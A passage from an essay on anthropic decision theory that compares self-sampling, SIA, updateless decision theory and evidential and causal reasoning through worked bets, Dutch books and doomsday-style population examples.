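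Plan B raises the chance of Large from 10% to 11%, so an average utilitarian values it at about 0.01 × (l − e). If the later people live exactly as well as the early ones, the plan is worth nothing on this view, however many later people there are. If they live worse, the plan has negative value, even if their lives are well worth living.

We can compare the most that each early person should give up for the plan, measured in whole early lives:

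| Welfare of later people | Total, no update | Total, updated by self-sampling | Average, no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of early people | 5 | 0.006 | Nothing, since the plan does harm |
| The same | 10 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Twice as high | 20 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Ten times as high | 100 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Averaging and self-sampling lead to similar decisions about Plan B when the later people live extremely well, but the match is only approximate, whereas it was exact for Plan A. Plan A changes people's welfare without changing how many people exist in each world. Plan B makes additional people more likely to exist, and the two views differ on whether that is good in itself. An average utilitarian can therefore support a plan for a far-future utopia and be indifferent to a plan for an equally large future of ordinary lives.

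### Betting on survival

This disagreement makes plans like Plan B a poor way to look for a doomsday argument in people's decisions. An average utilitarian who declines to help humanity survive may just not think that survival would raise the average. Armstrong avoids this problem by using a choice between two coupons, neither of which affects whether humanity survives.

Event X has probability p and guarantees humanity's survival. Event Y has the same probability but has nothing to do with survival. One coupon pays £1 if X happens and the other pays £1 if Y happens. With L people in the world if humanity survives and S if it does not, an average utilitarian values them as follows:

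Coupon on X = p/L

Coupon on Y = p × [p/L + (1 − p)/S]

Since L is larger than S, she prefers the coupon on Y. A pound raises the average less in a larger population, and the coupon on X pays only when the population is large. In the two-world example, with p at one half, she would pay up to 50 pence for the coupon on Y but only about a tenth of a penny for the coupon on X.

Someone who saw these prices and assumed she was a total utilitarian would infer that she gives Large a probability of 1/1001, the same probability the doomsday argument gives. In *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong calls this the apparent revealed probability. It differs from her real credence only for rewards that depend on survival, and the difference disappears if the population would be the same size either way.

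Armstrong attributes this to a quirk of the agent's preferences rather than a fear of doom. She believes that X and Y are equally likely, and a total utilitarian with the same beliefs would value the coupons equally. She would make the same choice if she knew nothing about her place in history, because population size alone explains it. If she expects the later people to live ten times as well as the early ones, she will make a sacrifice to bring Large about, though she would pay almost nothing for a coupon whose payout depends on it.

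A reader of the post asked whether we should behave as if the risk were higher anyway. Armstrong answered that a consistent average utilitarian should and a total utilitarian should not. But "behave as if" has to refer to bets like the one on X. The low price gives an average utilitarian no reason to spend more on preventing extinction or to give up on the future.

The effect is also much weaker if the population grows slowly. Armstrong considers a generation that can use a resource or save it for the next generation, who would get r times as much welfare from it. If the next generation exists with probability p, a total utilitarian saves the resource if p × r is greater than 1. If each generation multiplies the number of people who have ever lived by q, an average utilitarian saves it only if p × r is greater than q. If p is 99% and q is 1.1, the total utilitarian saves the resource when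 r is above about 1.01, and the average utilitarian when r is above about 1.11.

### Paying to avoid a late obstacle

Total utilitarians can also seem to fear doom. Armstrong shows this by turning Katja Grace's SIA argument for a late obstacle into a decision.

Suppose an early obstacle and a late one are equally likely, and a late obstacle would stop our civilisation with probability p. We can pay a cost C to avoid it, and we gain a benefit B if this saves us. If we consider only our own civilisation, we should pay if:

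C < Bp/2

Now suppose our civilisation is the only one at our stage if the obstacle is early, but one of n if it is late. If we care equally about all of them and they decide as we do, the policy of paying costs C in the early case. In the late case, it costs nC and brings an expected benefit of nBp. The two cases are equally likely, so we should pay if nBp is greater than (n + 1)C, or:

C < Bp × n/(n + 1)

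If n is 1,000, we should sacrifice up to 0.999Bp instead of 0.5Bp. We would act as if we were 99.9% sure that the obstacle is late, as an SIA reasoner would be, even though we give it a probability of one half. The limit is higher because there are 1,000 times as many civilisations to help if the obstacle is late. If we averaged the losses and gains over civilisations of equal size, the limit would return to 0.5Bp.

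### What does a selfish person want?

A selfish early person who will die before the later people arrive loses 1 unit from Plan A in either world, so they should refuse it whatever b is. Linked decisions make no difference, because the other early people can't do anything for this person in return.

The case is different for someone who might live into the large future. Suppose that if Large is true, each early person who gives up 1 unit for Plan A has a 10% chance of living into that future and gaining 50 units for themselves. Their expected gain is 5 units in Large, or 2.5 units overall if Large has even odds, so giving up 1 unit is worthwhile. At those odds, the expected gain in Large has to exceed 2 units. If they updated by self-sampling, it would have to exceed 1,001 units, so they would refuse.

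This assumes that we know what a selfish person cares about, which ADT does not settle. In 2011, Armstrong concluded that selfish agents act like average utilitarians and so bet as if they held SSA. In the 2017 paper, he distinguishes two ways of being selfish. Suppose the machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or her double Snow White after heads, and both of them after tails. If Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about this particular person, and a world with only Snow White in it has no value for her either way. If she is psychologically selfish, she cares about whichever of them exists after heads, but only about herself after tails. For a coupon at price x, her expected gains are:

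Physically selfish: 1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4

Psychologically selfish: 1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

So she pays up to £2/3 if she is physically selfish, as if she held SIA, and up to £1/2 if she is psychologically selfish, as if she held SSA. The same paper later says that a selfish Presumptuous Philosopher should bet at even odds, which is right only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish.

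For the early person who might live into the large future, both definitions give the threshold of 2 units, because the same early people exist in Small and Large. But another ambiguity remains. The machine creates one Beauty in Room 1 after heads, and one in each of Rooms 1 and 2 after tails. Wei Dai asked how much a selfish Beauty who learns that she is in Room 1 should pay for a ticket that pays $1 on heads.

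Armstrong replied that learning her room changes what she wants as well as what she knows. Before she learns it, she reasons that after tails she has only a 50% chance of being the one who pays, so she would commit to paying up to $2/3. Once she knows she is in Room 1, she cares only about the person there and would pay no more than $1/2. If she breaks her commitment, others may be able to exploit the change by trading with her before and after she learns her room.

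Being early is like being in Room 1. If a selfish person chooses as though they did not yet know when they would live, they have only one chance in 1,000 of being early in Large. They should require an expected gain of 1,001 units before accepting the chance to live into the large future, just as if they had updated by self-sampling. In the original Plan A, where no early person lives that long, they should pay if b exceeds 1.002, because they might be one of the people who benefit. If they instead start from the person they know themselves to be, they should require 2 units in the first case and refuse to pay in the original Plan A.

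The correct starting point is unclear. The post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* points out that we cannot settle the machine case by asking what Beauty would have committed to, since she did not exist before the machine created her. Likewise, none of us chose a policy before being born. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai considers whether we should freeze our current selfish values or rewind them to an earlier state. He reaches no firm conclusion, and suspects that selfishness raises as many hard philosophical problems as altruism does.

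## Whether declining to update answers the question

Under UDT, the early people carry out Plan A if b exceeds about 0.002, and they never have to say how probable Large is for someone who lives early. Some conclude that there is nothing more to ask. Others think the early people still do not know what to believe about Large, even though they know what to do.

### Is there anything left to believe?

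The forum post *another attempt to explain udt* describes a bold way to dissolve the question. When Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and think of herself as all her copies at once until she learns the day. An early person could likewise think of themselves as everyone who has the same evidence, in both Small and Large, so "Which world am I in?" would have no single answer.

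But acting as if there were no fact does not show that there is none. A calendar in Beauty's room would show which day it is, and humanity's future will eventually turn out to be large or not.

Paul Christiano, quoted in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, makes a more moderate argument. He thinks that principles such as simplicity can help us choose a prior, but that updating is not one of them. In the asteroid survey, people who chose a policy from the prior revised no probabilities, yet they acted exactly as they would have if they had updated by Bayes' rule. If updating only describes what happens inside a good calculation, people with the right policy don't need to ask how being early affects the probability of Large.

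Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the essay in 2024, calls the position behind this "pragmatism". Pragmatists consider an updating rule reasonable only if you use it to choose your actions and those actions meet standards such as never leading to a certain loss. He asks whether you would give up on having reasonable beliefs if you only ever made one decision, with no series of bets to win or lose. Anyone who would not seems to want reasonable beliefs for some other reason. He also finds it odd to use principles of good reasoning to choose between priors but not between updating rules.

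### Counting the same people twice

DiGiovanni defends agents that update on their own position and then follow evidential decision theory (EDT). Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what everyone who reasons the same way will choose, and adds up the results of all those choices. Critics object that the agent counts these people once in its probabilities and again in its results.

Christiano's example does not involve an uncertain number of people. You think a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and then a calculator that is right 99% of the time displays "true". Somebody offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If you are 99% confident that it is true, the bet has an expected loss of about $9.

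Now suppose that a great many copies of you, in a vast universe, have calculators like yours, and that you care about what all of you win. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true" and bet as you do. If it is false, only 1% do. For each copy in the universe, an updating evidential agent values the bet at:

0.99 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000 ≈ $0.88

It therefore accepts, and it would risk up to $9,801 to win $1. Under the prior, the policy of betting whenever the calculator displays "true" has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01 × $1,000, a loss of about $4.50 per copy. The updating deciders who expected $910 from answering yea made the same mistake.

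A lottery gives an even stranger result. Suppose you have $10 for charity and could spend it on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the same charity. You can cheaply make 1,000 copies of yourself who believe they are facing this choice. If you resolve to buy the ticket and make the copies only if it wins, nearly everyone who seems to face the choice will exist in the winning case. By SIA, the chance of winning is 10.01/11, or 91%, so the plan seems to raise $91, although on average it raises only $1. DiGiovanni accepts that arranging good news for oneself in this way is counterintuitive, but he thinks the objection resembles familiar ones to EDT that don't involve counting observers.

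An agent deciding on Plan A has little opportunity to count people twice. The same number of early people decide in Small and in Large, so an evidential agent that accepts SIA requires b to exceed 0.002, as a UDT agent does. If Large also contains 100 simulated copies of each early person, and they pay too, double counting lowers the threshold only from about 0.1021 to 0.1011. Double counting also doesn't explain why people who accept self-sampling require 1.002, because that figure comes from the later people, not the people who decide. Anyone who thinks the doomsday argument leads to bad decisions therefore needs an objection other than double counting.

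### Losing money however the coin lands

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one at a time but that are certain to lose money together. DiGiovanni describes one that the philosopher Rachael Briggs devised for Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once after heads and twice after tails. If we set the small sums that make each bet attractive at $1, the results are:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
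|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Monday, on waking | −$19 | +$6 |
| Tuesday, on waking | asleep | +$6 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, heads and tails are equally likely, so the Sunday bet is worth $1.50. When Beauty wakes, she accepts SIA and gives tails a probability of 2/3. She also follows EDT, so she assumes that if she wakes twice, she will accept twice. The waking bet then seems worth 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67. She accepts every bet and loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

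A causal decision theorist who is 2/3 sure of tails counts only the current bet, expects to lose about $2.33, and refuses. An evidential decision theorist who gives tails a probability of 1/2 expects to lose $3.50 and also refuses. Briggs proved that both agents are safe from Dutch books. But Conitzer (2015) points out in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

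Conitzer drops this assumption. In his version, Beauty always wakes on both days, and two coins determine the colours of her rooms. Monday's room is white or black. Tuesday's room is either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

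| Bet | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is white or black |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Monday | −24 | +9 |
| Tuesday | none | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. It is equally likely to be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room, so there is a 2/3 chance that Tuesday's room is not grey. SIA and self-sampling agree, because she wakes twice in every case. White and black are interchangeable in the experiment, so if she accepts the bet in a white room, she should expect to accept it in a black one too. The bet then seems to be worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24, or 4, so she takes it. A causal decision theorist refuses because she expects it to return only 22 for her 24.

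Always accepting the waking bets loses 3 on average. Beauty overlooks this because being in the white room rules out a black room on Monday followed by a grey room on Tuesday, the only case where accepting in a black room would cost her money. If she compares policies before the experiment, she includes that case, so under UDT she accepts the first bet and refuses the others.

Christopher Hitchcock's older Dutch book against a credence of 1/2 in heads works only if Beauty follows causal decision theory. The preprint *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends that credence against it by arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. Rejecting causal decision theory protects Beauty from Hitchcock's bets, but if she follows evidential decision theory instead, she is still vulnerable to Conitzer's.

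### Is a certain loss a mistake?

DiGiovanni replies that Beauty can escape Briggs's Dutch book if she can commit in advance. On Sunday, she can see that accepting every bet loses $2, so she would commit to accepting only the Sunday bet. If she cannot commit, she wakes up believing that tails is twice as likely as heads and that accepting now means accepting on both days. Given those beliefs, the waking bet is a good one, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to judge it from a point of view she no longer holds.

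Foreseeing this on Sunday would not save her. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 whatever she does later, and without it she would lose an average of $3.50. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $3.50 for a way to bind herself.

DiGiovanni denies that this makes her later belief wrong. He points to the philosopher Brian Hedden's view that the stages of one person's life are, for this purpose, like different people. Groups of rational people often produce results that are bad for all of them, and we do not conclude that one of them was irrational.

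Unlike Sleeping Beauty, who can consider the odds on Sunday before the experiment begins, the early people have always known that they were early. An early person who accepts self-sampling can therefore turn down half a unit for each later person and say that the even odds belong to a point of view nobody has had. A supporter of UDT can answer that refusing still gives worse results on average across the histories the prior allows. DiGiovanni admits that he cannot refute someone who takes this as a basic principle.

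He also argues that refusing to update can go wrong by the same standard. Ten people enter a room, and God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket; if it lands tails, they all do. In one version, each person in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays $5 after heads and costs $1 after tails. Someone who does not update on her jacket, and cares only about herself, gives heads a probability of 1/2 and expects to gain $2. But a policy of accepting loses her 25 cents on average, because she has only a one in ten chance of getting a jacket after heads. If she updates, she gives heads a probability of 1/11 and refuses the deal.

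This case and Conitzer's are a problem for people who give up most updating but still choose each act separately. UDT avoids the problem as long as the person in the red jacket evaluates her policy from the perspective of someone who might not have received a red jacket. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay objects that a flaw in one theory does not excuse the same flaw in another.

### Should beliefs depend on a theory of decision?

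DiGiovanni's main argument is that a bad fit between updating and EDT is not evidence about the world. Beauty is safe from Briggs's bets if she follows causal decision theory and gives tails a probability of 2/3, or if she follows EDT and gives it 1/2. If she set her probability to stay safe from these bets, it would depend on how confident she was in each decision theory. It would also depend on her values, because the double counting depends on her caring about what her other selves win.

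The same commenter compares the combination to making purple paint. You can add the red before or after the blue, but if you add it both times, you get the wrong colour. Similarly, Beauty can account for her second awakening in the probabilities or in the winnings, but not in both. DiGiovanni answers that SIA is a claim about what to believe and EDT is a claim about what to do, so they serve different purposes.

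His own case for updating does not mention bets. The probability that you would find yourself early in a given world is the probability that you would exist in it, multiplied by the probability that you would be early if you did. Applied to Small and Large, this gives:

| Assumption | Small | Large | Odds, Small to Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| You had to exist, as the person you are | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 to 1 |
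| You had to exist, but could have been anyone | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1/1000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| You could have been anyone, and more people made you likelier to exist | 1/1000 × 1 | 1 × 1/1000 | 1 to 1 |

The middle row is self-sampling and the last is SIA. (Only ratios matter, so the table sets the chance of existing in Large at 1.) DiGiovanni finds self-sampling somewhat more convincing than SIA on these grounds, though he has some sympathy for the first row. The commenter objects that he assumes you could have been somebody else. The doomsday argument depends on this assumption, and the derivation does not establish it. However, a person can also deny the assumption without mentioning Dutch books, so what to believe does seem to be a separate question.

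In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni extends his criticism to anyone who picks a decision theory because they like its answers. He imagines a friend who plays a dice game because it feels right, then chooses probabilities that make the game look profitable. DiGiovanni thinks an intuition about what to choose can help us find reasons but is not itself a reason. Some philosophers say, for example, that you are an algorithm that runs wherever your copies are. He thinks they are reasoning backwards if they believe this only because it tells them to cooperate with a copy. He adds that the same objection would arguably undermine most Dutch book arguments.

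The argument from the deciders problem is less vulnerable. The deciders have a reason to answer nay, because the charity will then receive $700, compared with an average of $550 if they answer yea. DiGiovanni can resist this argument only by denying that the deciders should still care about that average after learning that they are deciders.

### Can a causal reasoner reach the same policy?

Perhaps an agent can update, reason causally and still follow the policy that looks best beforehand. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist normally takes both, because the choice cannot change what is in them. But the predictor may have simulated you,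 and you might be the simulation. If you are, taking only the second box causes the predictor to fill it. If you assign that a probability of 0.5, taking only the second box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, in expectation.

If everyone whose behaviour depends on yours is an exact copy of you, an earlier result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein applies. The policy that is best according to the prior is then always compatible with causal reasoning, provided you weight each situation you might be in by the expected number of copies in it, as SIA does. Plan A fits this result, since an early person who reasons causally and accepts SIA has the same threshold, 0.002, as one who follows UDT.

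Cooper and colleagues extend the result to people who are not exact copies. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora thinks much as Dorothea does but is more indecisive, and she makes the decision twice, forgetting the first time. Dorothea can model her twin as running three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, then doing what most of them do with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. This gives six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea is 6/7 sure she is simulated. With these beliefs, she can be content to stay silent with probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy as judged from the prior.

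But she could also settle on either of two other policies. If she expects to testify for certain, or to stay silent with a probability of about 0.36, causal reasoning gives her no reason to change. In the paper's units of utility, the three policies are worth about 2.19, 2.08 and 1.68. A causal reasoner can settle on the third, which is the worst of all possible policies. UDT rules this out by comparing whole policies.

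The method also requires the other person's behaviour to change continuously with yours. In some cases where their behaviour jumps suddenly, no reasonable beliefs about your location will always make causal reasoning compatible with the best policy.

The beliefs that Cooper and colleagues consider cannot depend on what the agent values, so they avoid part of DiGiovanni's complaint. But Theodora is not running any simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should identify with anything that is certain to act as you do, whether or not it simulates you. Someone who wants their beliefs to describe the world could use the 6/7 to make a decision without thinking they are probably inside their twin's head.

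### Updateless choices and ordinary beliefs

Carlsmith, who defends SIA, advises people who worry that their later choices will conflict with their earlier policies to choose updatelessly, but without giving up epistemology. DiGiovanni quotes Carlsmith's surprise that some people adjust their beliefs to bet a particular way "instead of just, you know, betting that way". The obvious reply is that beliefs held separately from choices don't affect what people do. Carlsmith reports that Carl Shulman compared holding them to being a Democrat who opposes every Democratic policy. But selfish people, causal reasoners and average utilitarians will still want to know whether the doomsday argument is sound, and Carlsmith does not want the answer to depend on ethical assumptions that they reject.

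In the comments on DiGiovanni's essay, Wei Dai doubts that updating will remain common among agents that can modify themselves. An agent may expect its future self to do things it now dislikes, but also to be better at working out what to do. It therefore has reason to make itself updateless and remove any special concern for itself, rather than commit its future self to a particular act. If most agents do this, nearly all observer-moments will belong to agents that do not update. Wei Dai finds it strange that updating could be correct if almost no agents did it.

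DiGiovanni does not find it strange, because those agents' earlier selves had reasons to bind them not to update, and nobody has bound us. He agrees that an agent may have good reason to become updateless, but thinks it should then keep the probabilities it has at that moment, which may already reflect its place in history.

### Which facts belong in the prior?

For Plan A, when the early people become updateless can matter more than whether they do. If they accept the doomsday argument and then become updateless, they start with a probability of 1/1001 for Large and require b to exceed 1.002. If they instead go back to the odds they would have given without considering their own position, they require b to exceed only 0.002. UDT's formula works with either prior and does not determine which one is right.

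Wei Dai argues that it is hard to know how far back to rewind. Suppose you resolve to become updateless with today's prior once you have solved the relevant philosophical problems. You could then reflect that at 15 you would have made the same resolution with an earlier prior if you had known about updatelessness. It is a historical accident that you did not, and you can now correct it. DiGiovanni replies that a hypothetical earlier self's preferences are not his, so he has no mistake to correct. Another commenter questions fixing anything permanently, and asks whether you would have wanted your ten-year-old self to have that power over you.

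With ordinary evidence, the date often makes no difference. Early people will respond to the asteroid survey in the same way whether they fix their prior before it or after it. But every history in the example has the same early people, so the doomsday argument can affect a UDT agent's choice only if it is already in the prior. To say that UDT avoids the doomsday argument is therefore to assume that the prior leaves it out. (The date can also matter for ordinary evidence when a choice affects worlds that the evidence has ruled out, as in counterfactual mugging.)

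Mathematical knowledge raises a similar problem. An agent needs some mathematics to evaluate policies, but if its prior already contained every mathematical truth, it would have nothing left to work out, not even what other agents will do. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai (2023) says it is unclear how to make the most obvious form of updatelessness about logical facts work.

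You could also treat the prior as a measure of how much you care about each possible world. Giving Large a weight of one half would then express a value, and no evidence could show that the value was mistaken. DiGiovanni rejects this interpretation because, when he forms beliefs, he does not seem to be asking how much he cares about different worlds.

### Values that refer to "me, now"

In UDT's formula, the value U(w, π) depends on a world and on the policy people follow in it, but not on which of those people you are. Wei Dai points out that the theory assumes agents have no special concern for themselves, although humans seem to have such concern.

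Such concern can conflict with itself over time. Suppose you are about to split into two people, A and B. A can then press a button that costs A $1 and gives B $2. Before the split, you would want A to press it, because you are equally likely to become either person and would gain 50 cents on average. After the split, A has no selfish reason to press it. You could have prevented this by giving yourself a lasting concern for both people before the split, but A has no selfish reason to acquire that concern afterward.

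Selfish early people are like A after the split, and UDT gives them no reason to choose as if they did not know they were early.

Wei Dai also doubts a claim he helped popularize, that different approaches to anthropic reasoning are really different preferences, and he asks where those preferences would come from if the claim were right. Armstrong's results match self-sampling with averaging and SIA with adding in certain bets, but someone who cannot choose between self-sampling and SIA may find it just as hard to choose between averaging and adding.

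Two of Wei Dai's other doubts concern linked choices. UDT assumes that agents can read their own source code, but humans cannot, so it is unclear how they should work out whose decisions depend on theirs. UDT agents can also lose out by cooperating. If many of them and a few causal decision theorists meet in random pairs for a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and nobody knows who is who, the causal decision theorists do better. Wei Dai proposed UDT, but by 2023 he was not sure "whether UDT is even on the right track".

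### When the totals are infinite

The formula also requires us to add up everyone's welfare, which may be impossible if the universe is infinite. Suppose there are infinitely many civilisations like Large, and all of them carry out Plan A with b at 0.5. If we repeatedly count one early person and then 999 later people, the total rises by 498.5 units each time. If we instead count 999 early people and then one later person, it falls by 998.5 each time. Both orders eventually include everybody, so the plan has no definite total value until we choose an order. Plan B has a different problem, because there will be infinitely many good lives with or without it.

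Comparing densities, as Ćirković suggested for SIA, would help with Plan A. Any large enough region contains about 999 later people for each early one, so the plan produces a clear gain per unit of volume. But the answer would depend on where people are in space, which does not normally matter to someone who adds up welfare. Cooper and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that every decision problem ends, which makes the expected number of decisions finite.

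The sums can fail to converge even if every possible world is finite. Suppose there could be 2, 4, 8 or more later people for each early person, without limit, and that these possibilities have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If Plan A gives each later person b units, each possibility adds b to the expected benefit per early person, so the total is infinite. Under UDT, total utilitarians should therefore choose Plan A for any b above zero. SIA gives the same result, because it leaves the prior unchanged. Self-sampling divides each prior by the population, which makes the sum finite and gives a threshold for b of about 0.31. An average utilitarian who does not update has the same threshold.

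A limit on how good a history can be would also keep the sum finite. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni considers such a limit in a new version of Pascal's mugging. An honest stranger asks for $5,000 that you would otherwise give to a malaria charity, and offers a one-in-a-trillion chance of turning the whole accessible universe into a utopia. You could refuse because this utopia would not be a trillion times better than saving a life. DiGiovanni accepts this as a possible reason only if you find it convincing in its own right, not because it lets you avoid paying. Supporters of UDT who set a limit on value would likewise need a better reason than avoiding infinite sums.
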